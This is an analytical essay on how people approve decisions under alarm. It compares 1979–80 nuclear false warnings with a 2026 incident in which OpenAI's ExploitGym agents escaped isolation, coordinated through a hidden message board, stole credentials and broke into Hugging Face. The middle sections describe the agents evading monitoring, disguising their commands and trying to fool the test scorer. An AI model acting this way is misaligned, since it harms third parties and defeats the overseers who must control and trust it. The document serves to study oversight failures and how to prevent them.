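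They could also check the warning against something the same fault had not affected. On 9 November and 3 June, the false data had entered the system after the sensors, so the sensors' readings showed within a minute or so that it was false. The check is harder when a sensor is wrong. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Odom got a phone call saying that a West Coast radar had detected a submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

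Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have started a NUCFLASH conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general. He considered it but decided against it, because no second radar had picked up the missile and the predicted moment of impact was passing with no sign of it. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the false track to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) had reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigation made this explanation look less likely.

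Checklists and training had prepared the officers to ask whether the satellites and radars agreed and whether the pattern looked like an attack. But Hart and Goldwater doubted that a checklist could cover every case, and they noted an air of confusion on 3 June after the officers had concluded that the data were false. They asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

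We can't tell from these alarms, because every one of them was false. Someone who dismissed all warnings without looking at a screen would have had a perfect record in 1979 and 1980. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

Finally, the officers could take precautions before deciding whether the attack was real. Bomber crews can start their engines and turn them off again, which protects the aircraft if the attack is real and does little harm if it isn't. Brown explained that some bombers were always in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they waited on the ground and had to get ready at any warning, however doubtful. After June, SAC tightened the rule so that crews would normally wait until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or the sensors' direct data supported it.

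Such precautions are riskier if the other side can see them. After the November alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter to say how dangerous it had been. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert with their own. A Pentagon official would say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

Waiting was also easier because relations between the two countries were not at their worst. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension made people sceptical of the November warning from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the Archive cites, thought officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers if the alarms had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair, another critic, thought the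 safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans came to include launching missiles during an attack, which a president could do only by not waiting.

### Ratifying the briefer's judgement

A president who joined the last conference would have been the least informed person on the line. At 150 words a minute, he could have heard 450 to 1,050 words in three to seven minutes if he asked no questions. He could not have inspected the radar data, and would not have known how to read them. It is fair to object that such a president only ratifies his briefer's judgement of whether there is an attack, and his approval may give that judgement more authority than it deserves.

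Odom's memo about the October alarm supports the objection. He was pleased that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but he admitted that they would have had only uncertain data and that nobody could have made a confident decision from it.

The reply is that a good procedure relies on the approver accepting this part of the briefing. The duty officers were better placed than any president to say whether missiles were coming. The people Hart and Goldwater questioned generally agreed that one organisation should assess an attack and another should manage the response, because the two jobs involve different considerations. On this view, the president accepts the specialists' assessment and uses his own judgement to decide what to do.

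The president can prepare for his part well before any warning call. After Carter visited the Pentagon's command center in January 1978, Odom noted that the president had seemed unaware of some of the warning satellites' weaknesses. In a memo that August, published by the National Security Archive, Odom recommended exercises with four or five scenarios of limited nuclear war, which he thought could teach the president and his advisers a great deal. Someone who has worked through the options in advance can make an informed decision, by the definition used here, after a short briefing, because the briefing only has to cover what is happening now.

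I think the reply is right if the briefer is reliable, but on 3 October NORAD was confident and wrong.

An approver can guard against this by knowing to ask one question, which in this case was whether both the satellites and the radars had seen the missiles. The answer would have shown within seconds that the alarms of October and November 1979 and June 1980 were false. It would not have settled the March 1980 alarm, because Soviet submarines really had launched missiles in an exercise, and one possible path reached Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Nobody could say where the missiles would land until the radars had tracked them for a few more minutes.

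The director depends on her briefing in the same way, whether it comes from the engineer or an AI-written summary, but she has fewer safeguards. The engineer has not sorted through a dozen such alarms a day, and he may have no agreed list of questions. She can still ask whether two independent records show the data leaving, such as the agent's own log and the company's record of network traffic. If only one does, she can have the agent cut off from the network and leave the cluster running while somebody checks the other record.

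## OpenAI's on-call decisions around the Hugging Face intrusion

Every missile warning of 1979 and 1980 was false, so the duty officers never had to recognise a real attack. In the summer of 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, received real alarms. After the first one, they let the test that had caused it continue. Two weeks later, AI agents from another run of the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

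The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. Over about two months, agents in this and other runs used flaws in shared software to exchange messages and reach the internet, then used leaked login details and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

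Nearly everything public about how OpenAI's staff responded comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On the same day, three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined what the agents did, after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's own response was outside their remit, so nobody independent has checked OpenAI's timeline of what its staff did. All times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer.

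### 27 June: an alarm with an explanation

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep in OpenAI's research network. In a port sweep, a program tries many machines to see which will accept a connection. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using Artifactory, a store of software packages, to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

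OpenAI's report doesn't include the times of the alert and the advice, or the reasons for the advice. A likely reason is that the test seemed to explain the alarm, since people expect agents in a hacking test to hack. But ExploitGym gives each agent a particular program to attack, so a sweep of the wider network was already out of bounds.

Going by the published facts, the responders knew which agents were behind the alarm and roughly what they were doing, but not how far they had got. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory at 20:15 the evening before, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts for themselves. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. They also may not have known that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks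 before Hugging Face breach* counts both episodes among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The advice was inadequate on what would happen if nobody acted, which people need to know to make an informed decision. The agents carried on for another week, until they overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working late on 4 July.

### 5 July: a repair without the message board

The outage set off an alert the next day, a Sunday. While restoring the service, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. They found a user account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with added scripts that could run commands, and concluded that somebody or something had taken over the software at administrator level. Later that day they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16, five hours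 and 26 minutes after they opened the incident.

In two days, the responders blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board, or understand the significance of agents in separate runs talking to each other. To them, the incident looked like a security flaw that a repair would fix. The board would have shown them a large group of agents that had been sharing techniques for weeks and would probably look for another way out. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online, and had a new message board by 16:01.

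Whoever approved the restart may well have known what had broken and how the engineers had fixed it, but did not predict what the agents would do next. Such prediction is level 3 of situation awareness. The responders may have had the evidence for it, since the storage they preserved presumably included the agents' old messages.

### 17 July: a customer's question

Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The system appeared to be built on a tool for security research, and Hugging Face did not know which model it used.

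The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July.

A company that reads about a break-in at a supplier naturally wonders whether it is a victim too. The disclosure named no suspect, but it described a swarm of agents with security tools. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that agents in its own security tests had taken over one of its servers. Anyone who knew both facts had reason to ask whether OpenAI's agents were also behind the break-in. OpenAI's report doesn't reveal whether the people who contacted Hugging Face knew about the events of 5 July. If they didn't, they were like the captain of flight 447, whom nobody told about the stall warning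 when he returned to the cockpit.

### 19 and 20 July: five and a half hours

At 12:03 on 19 July, another Sunday, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests connected with Artifactory. It was 5:03 a.m. at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, though the on-call staff may have been elsewhere. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Meanwhile, the agents went much further into OpenAI's own systems.

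| Minutes since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The monitoring tool raises the alert. |
| 160 | Agents steal tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some that belong to the monitoring tool. |
| 236 | Agents gain full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. |
| 285 | An agent creates a new administrator account in Artifactory. |
| 331 | An agent solves the evaluation task it had been set. |
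| 334 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 772 | Responders delete the new administrator account. |

The responders knew that an ExploitGym run had caused the alarm and that the agents had gone well beyond their task, but they had no evidence yet that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in on its own systems, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Neither company could easily have made the connection alone. As with the missile warnings, people understood the situation once they compared two independent records.

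Shutting down the agents also took longer than ordering the shutdown. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving this family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running. An approver who is told that a shutdown is complete should perhaps ask how the engineers checked.

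### The agents' 13 hours

An agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's production machines, which handle live data, at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from that one machine to administrator access across several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's detailed report, puts the theft of the credential that opened the clusters at 22:43, about six and a half hours after the first command.

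If OpenAI had received an alert at the first command and taken as long to respond as it did on 19 July, it would have begun stopping the runs at 21:41, an hour before the agents got that credential. If the approver had needed another hour to get oriented, the stop would not have begun until about the time the agents got it. OpenAI's next alert actually came almost eight days after the first command.

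Hugging Face's own alarms did not reach its staff in time either. According to Trackr's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, Hugging Face's detection software had connected the suspicious signals but neither raised the alert's priority nor paged the on-call team. In noze's summary, nothing had connected them, but Hugging Face credits the discovery to that kind of correlation, so Trackr's version is more likely. The security team cut the agents' network access on the Monday, and the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14, 46 hours after the first command. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

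### Reading 17,600 actions

The break-in left an enormous record. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. At ten seconds an action, reading them all would take one person

17,600 × 10 = 176,000 seconds, or about 49 hours.

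That is six eight-hour working days, without a pause to think or look anything up. Reading one line per cluster would take about 17 hours, but somebody would have to do the grouping first.

One person could not realistically have followed the agents live, either. According to noze, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, about one every 11 seconds. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 21 hours.

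The ten seconds are a guess. The real figure could be higher, because the agents had encrypted much of what they sent and a simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets. It could also be lower, because most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026) and a reader could skip those if she knew which ones they were, though a failed attempt can still show what the agents were after.

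Hugging Face's staff ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, but these refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

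That estimate fits the 49 hours reasonably well, but the company published no start or finish time for the analysis. The estimate also probably covers only the first reconstruction. The disclosure came three days after the intrusion ended, and the detailed timeline two weeks after.

The outside investigators had even more to read. Their main source was a collection of over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, which would take 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they list this as a limitation of their findings. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage of a project, and they learned that it was an agent's name on their third visit, more than two weeks after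 the first.

The record was not fully trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, so a director who relies on an agent's own transcript should want to know whether it is the log the monitors see.

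People can also agree on what happened but disagree on why. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Responders can stop the agents without settling this disagreement, but the motive matters for restarting the test, because locking away the answers would do little about agents trying to fool the scorer.

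### Where the time went

The delays before and after each alarm were very different in length.

| Occasion | Before anyone at OpenAI looked into it | From the alarm to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 4 to 28 hours after agents gained administrator rights | Not published |
| 5 July | Almost nine days after agents gained those rights | The same day, but OpenAI gives no time for the decision |
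| 17 July | About six days after the first command at Hugging Face | No decision, because nobody suspected OpenAI's agents |
| 19 July | Not published for this activity; almost eight days after the first command at Hugging Face | At most 5 hours 34 minutes |

Most of the lost time was detection delay. Almost 188 hours passed between the first command at Hugging Face and the alert of 19 July, about 34 times as long as the responders then took to begin the shutdown. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames OpenAI's monitoring systems. Faster approval would not have shortened this delay, because nobody had yet asked for approval.

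The five and a half hours on 19 July are harder to divide up. They include the wait before somebody looked at the alert, orientation, the decision and any preparation for the shutdown. If someone on call in San Francisco picked up the alert at once, the later steps took over five hours. If nobody looked until 8 a.m. San Francisco time, those steps took two hours and 37 minutes. The responders may also have known the cause by nine and spent the rest of the time debating whether a shutdown was worth losing the runs.

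Separating these delays would require knowing when someone first opened the alert, when someone first linked it to ExploitGym, and when someone gave the order to stop. OpenAI may have these times in its paging and chat records. Some may become public, since CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 state attorneys general have asked the company for more detail and that Alabama's has issued a subpoena. Even then, the time when someone linked the alert to a test would show only that they had identified the source, as the responders had on 27 June.

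### Escalation or understanding?

One could reasonably object that the failure was one of escalation and had little to do with orientation. People inside OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again in June, but in July the leaders who could have acted on it did not know it existed. On this view, a phone call would have solved the problem. OpenAI's remedies are consistent with this, since the company is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, who has to join the response, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve their return to service.

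The objection is partly right. People cannot understand what they have not heard about, and Hugging Face's weekend looks like a clear case of a warning that never reached a person. The objection fits 27 June less well, because the on-call staff knew about the message board when the leaders did not, and still advised that the run could go on. They probably did not think the board was serious, which would explain both their advice and why they did not raise it further.

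On 5 July, OpenAI responded seriously to a far more alarming fact, that something had gained administrator control of a server in its research network, but it was running the evaluations again within two days. Telling the leaders about the board would have helped only if they, or someone with them, had worked out what it implied. OpenAI concedes that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to those leaders.

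The new rules may help because they make escalation depend less on whether the person on call understands what is happening. If the list includes unauthorised coordination between runs, as OpenAI plans, she has to report it even if she thinks it is harmless. But the list is based on a past incident, so someone will still have to recognise strange behaviour that isn't on it. More escalation also means more calls to people who were not following events and need time to get oriented.

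### Stopping first or understanding first

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when something concerning comes up. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause still relies on people, although CyberScoop describes it as automatic. OpenAI is still developing software that would stop an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

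The nuclear rule has machinery protect a plant while its crew works out what is wrong, whereas OpenAI's rule lets the agents run for up to half an hour before a pause. Doubt is now enough to pause them, so nobody has to understand the problem fully first. The rule would probably have changed the advice of 27 June, when the alert was plainly not a false positive. On 19 July, even if the notification and the assessment had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

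That calculation assumes the responders would have known what to pause. The alert on 19 July concerned requests linked to Artifactory, and the responders connected it to ExploitGym only later. They could have paused everything that used Artifactory without making that connection, but doing so might have interrupted a lot of ordinary research. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it did not publish how many harmless runs the same monitoring would flag. If there are many, staff may learn to dismiss the pages within the half hour.

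Responders have good reasons to want some understanding of an incident before they stop it. Shutting down a machine can destroy evidence, which is why the director in the running example hesitates to shut down the cluster. Stopping one run can also make responders think the danger is over when it isn't. On 19 July, agents from a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, even though those agents' runs had ended.

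Security specialists who studied the incident mostly favour acting early. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) is a first attempt by heads of corporate security to draw lessons from it. One of its writers, in a summary on the website of the training company SANS, recommends rebuilding systems from copies known to be clean rather than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary. The post-mortem also recommends giving named people authority in advance to shut agents down. Rebuilding removes whatever the agents left on a machine, even if nobody has found it, but it can't show what else they reached.

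Restarting safely takes much more understanding than stopping. To pause the agents on 27 June, the responders needed to know which run the agents were in, which they already knew, and whether a pause would destroy anything. To restart the evaluations safely on 7 July, OpenAI needed to know how the agents had got out, what they had shared and whether they would try again. It answered only the first question before restarting. A mistaken pause would have wasted some computing time, whereas the restart led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

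The engineer in the running example could therefore have standing authority to cut an agent off from the network and freeze its machines without erasing their memory. He would not have to wake the director first, so her orientation time would no longer count against the ten minutes. She would still decide when the agent could run again, but she could do that the next day, after somebody had read the logs.

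## Briefings written by AI for the person who must approve

Reading an incident's logs can take days, but Hugging Face estimated that its AI agents had done it in hours. A company could also have an AI write the director's briefing before anyone wakes her. She could read a 500-word briefing in two minutes, while the incident channel would take her twelve. But saving ten minutes helps little if she understands the briefing and not the incident.

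### Investigate first, page later

When an online service breaks, an alarm traditionally pages an engineer, who looks for the cause. In a newer arrangement, the alarm starts an AI agent, which searches the logs, diagnoses the problem and proposes an action for the engineer to approve. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, lists incident products from Datadog, New Relic, PagerDuty and several other suppliers. AI companies also use their own models this way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who learned at ten one evening that about 44 tests weren't running. He would once have spent an hour investigating, but he asked Claude, the company's AI model, which found that the tests had disappeared when a new feature went live that morning.

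*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), from a team at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday because answers from one of the AI models were stalling halfway through. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds later, an agent had posted a diagnosis on the incident ticket, with the effect on customers, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and replied with one sentence.

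The agent has an index of 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation, and opens the one that fits the alarm. It can read the team's logs and cloud accounts, and 96.9 per cent of its actions only read data. When a judgement is ambiguous, the system asks models from three companies and looks for more evidence if their answers differ. Every claim it posts links to the query that produced it.

Somarouthu works for the company that sells the tool, and the story is about a night when the tool worked. The 13 minutes and 35 seconds also end when the diagnosis appears on the ticket, so they cover the agent's time and not the engineer's. Even that would be too long for the director. In the running example, ten minutes remain when the engineer calls her, so the AI would have to start nearly six minutes before the call to leave her two minutes with the result.

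The Kiro diagnosis left the engineer to judge between two possible causes, a software bug and a change in capacity. AI models can get this kind of choice wrong. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, praised Claude's ability to search logs but found that it struggles to tell causes from correlations. According to daily.dev's summary of a press report on the talk, Claude once mistook a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. A cache stores results so that machines don't have to recompute them. Without it the machines had more work and probably did look overloaded, but that was a symptom. An approver who accepted the diagnosis might have paid for more machines and left the cache broken.

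According to the same summary, Claude caught a fraud that people would have missed. But it lacked the knowledge that staff build up about an old system, and its incident reviews were readable but shallow, which is a bad combination for a director who has no other source.

People's impressions of how much time AI saves them are also unreliable. *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool* (Salter, 2026) reports a question-and-answer session in which the incident specialist John Allspaw cites a 2025 METR study. Software developers in the study believed AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, when they had become 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved since then, but a company that wants to know how much time its briefings save should still measure it.

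### When the agent has already tried to fix it

Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, wants agents to fix what they can and call a human only for novel problems, with the evidence already assembled. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases. Hochstein worries about an agent that doesn't recognise its limits, tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again before a person gets involved. That person has to work out both the original fault, which was too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. Hochstein can even imagine the humans fighting agents that keep trying to help.

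A read-only agent cannot cause this. Long recommends read-only access during incidents, because any write access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. The Kiro agent is mostly read-only, so Hochstein's objection applies to Tane's plan more than to Kiro's. But a read-only agent can still do harm by persuading a person to take the wrong action.

### What wrong advice does to nurses

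Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, the AI's notes on relevant data, or both.

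*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants judged 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The measure seems to be how much more people worried about the emergencies than about the other patients. For example, if they rated emergencies 7 and other patients 4 without AI, the gap would be three points. A 60 per cent improvement would widen it to 4.8, a 100 per cent loss would remove it, and a 120 per cent loss would reverse it, so that people worried slightly more about the other patients.

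Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants did not reliably notice when the AI was wrong, even in many cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. The researchers don't attribute this to laziness. The AI's notes did not help people resist a bad prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar that Rayo said swept everything else away.

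Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found an even less favourable balance in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. Most participants in both experiments were students, so an experienced director might be less easily misled. But Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

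At the midpoints of the nurses' ranges, a correct AI prediction improves judgement by 60 per cent and a misleading one worsens it by 108 per cent. By a rough calculation, the AI's advice would do more harm than good if more than about 36 per cent of its predictions were misleading. These figures describe the AI at its best and worst, so the true threshold could be quite different. In an average, ten small improvements can also offset one missed emergency, which the researchers warn against.

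The briefings that reach a person tend to cover the hardest cases, so they can fall on the wrong side of such a threshold even if most AI tools seem to be on the safe side. Suppose an agent would get 95 of 100 alarms right, and under Tane's plan it handles the 80 easiest alone and pages someone about the other 20. If its five mistakes are all among those 20, a quarter of the briefings are wrong. If the agent improves and handles 90 alone but still fails on the same five, the briefings become less reliable, with half of them wrong. A good agent would admit uncertainty in some of those cases, which should do less harm than a confident mistake.

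### Approving work that looks fine

The nurses received advice about a patient, whereas an approver more often has to accept or refuse something an agent has done or wants to do. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about this. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Another recognised the problem only when an AI cited a nonexistent article.

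Thirty-six people then completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a less obvious fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked.

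They fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 less obvious faults that had a usable result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

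Participants fixed the remaining two faults by other routes. Nearly everyone did some checking, but the biggest loss came because much of it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund would not reveal the fault, but testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would, because the total should be zero. In five attempts, people produced evidence like this but did not see what it meant.

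Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79 per cent of failed attempts. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, because people who caught one fault and missed the other generally rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. So if the director says she checked less carefully than usual, her colleagues should probably believe her.

Successful attempts to find the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. The successful attempts included time spent repairing the code after finding the fault, so the extra five minutes were not all spent on understanding the problem. People were also not randomly assigned to look for longer, so the difference doesn't show that taking more time helped them succeed. Still, those who succeeded spent 62 per cent of their time without typing, against 43 per cent for the others, which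 fits with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the less obvious faults and beginners about 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed half of the faults that came straight after a failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

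These participants had asked for the code themselves, and their tasks were small enough for one person to understand completely. Neither is true of the director. She also can't rerun the incident with a test case, but she can ask a question whose answer would be different if the diagnosis were wrong. If the briefing attributes the traffic to a test that somebody forgot to announce, she can ask whether the outside server is on that test's list of permitted destinations. That question is the equivalent of the refund, unlike a generic check such as "Are you sure?"

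### The case for a briefing

The argument for AI briefings assumes that an approver spends most of her orientation time finding and reading evidence, that an AI can read the same evidence much faster and pick out what matters, and that someone who has read the AI's account understands the situation well enough to decide.

One person would need 49 hours to read the record of the Hugging Face intrusion, which strongly supports the premise about reading. A week before the Sunday alarm, the Kiro agent matched each of another model's errors to the record of where the request had gone, and traced 96.5 per cent of them to two of the isolated groups of machines that served the model. Somarouthu says that an engineer could have done this, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident. That seems right, and the director can't be expected to do it either if she has to decide within minutes.

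The other two premises are weaker, because an AI may leave out what matters, and the nurses followed the prediction even though they had the evidence in front of them.

### What the briefing leaves out

Any account of an incident leaves things out. In the session that Salter reports, Allspaw asks users of AI timelines which data the AI dismissed as unimportant and how it chose which events to include. Human watch-keepers also select, and the engineer on the phone may forget something. Long responds that people know how much weight to give a colleague's account because they remember that he has run the system for five years, or that he is often wrong but always confident. She puts AI mostly in the second group, and finds that its long output during an incident takes far more effort to evaluate than a colleague's brief remark.

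Kiro's remedy is to link each claim to its source, which makes fabrication easier to catch. But if a briefing makes 12 claims and the director needs 30 seconds to open and read each source, checking them all takes the full six minutes she has at her screen. She can check two or three, so she should pick the ones that would change her answer if they were wrong.

The engineer also can't follow a link to something the briefing doesn't mention. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using a message board and evidently did not think it serious. An AI that shared this judgement would have left the board out, and every link in its briefing would still have worked. The AI would help more by listing which records it searched, which it could not reach, and which unusual events it found but could not explain. The engineer could then notice that nobody has looked at, say, the network traffic.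 This would make the briefing longer, and the AI would still decide what counts as unusual. The lists of changes in the simulated-radar experiments have the same limit.

### Seeing the answer first

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on this effect, known as anchoring, and recommend that approvers record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. But an uninvolved approver has no view at the start, so she would need to read the facts in chronological order, then write down what she thinks, and then see the AI's diagnosis.

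In the nurse experiment, the AI's notes without a prediction helped nurses when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, as its predictions did, but less strongly. This suggests that an approver who sees selected facts and no verdict would be harder to mislead but would also gain less when the AI was right. The notes were also slanted, since the AI chose what to point out.

Another remedy is to show the approver two explanations and the evidence that would separate them. The Kiro diagnosis left two causes open but didn't include that evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments, but they admit that users may prefer systems that don't slow them down. Someone woken at 3 a.m. would probably prefer that too, so the company should settle the format during the day.

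They also argue that better explanations and logs will not solve the problem, partly because people seldom study explanations closely and an explanation can itself anchor their judgment. The results with nurses and medical students support this view, though neither experiment tested a recommendation that came after the reader had committed to a view.

### When the writer may be a suspect

In an ordinary outage, the agent that writes the briefing plays no part in the fault, but it may depend on the service that failed. Somarouthu's team runs the service that carries every request from Kiro's programs to the AI models, and the investigating agent is one of those programs. Unless the team has given the agent another route to the models, a bad enough outage of that service would also stop the investigation.

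The director's incident is worse because an AI agent caused it. If the same agent writes the account, she is relying on the agent whose actions are in question. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or presenting unsupported results. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised the commands they ran. Few people would propose letting the agent report on itself in such a case, so the realistic worry is that a second AI from the same company, perhaps a copy of the same model, will write the account.

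If a copy of the first agent writes the briefing, it can mislead the approver without lying. It may share the first agent's idea of what is normal and describe a sweep of the network as routine testing. Training could make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, their systems will learn from tired approvers to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in a research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

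The obvious reply is to use independent sources. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check its success, its compliance with rules and its important side effects against evidence outside the model's own account. They would compare the state of the world with the goal rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. For the director, that means a network record that the agent could not write to, summarised by a model from another company. Hugging Face ended up with something like this by accident when it had to switch to a model it could run itself.

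Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so they are only partly independent, and agreement among Kiro's three is weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar. In July, OpenAI's agents also read secrets that belonged to its monitoring tool, so somebody has to check that the separate record is still separate. Comparing a whole summary with the raw log, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for audits, takes too long for a ten-minute decision. A company can make this comparison afterwards for a sample of briefings and give the approver the error rate before her next call.

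### Questions before approval

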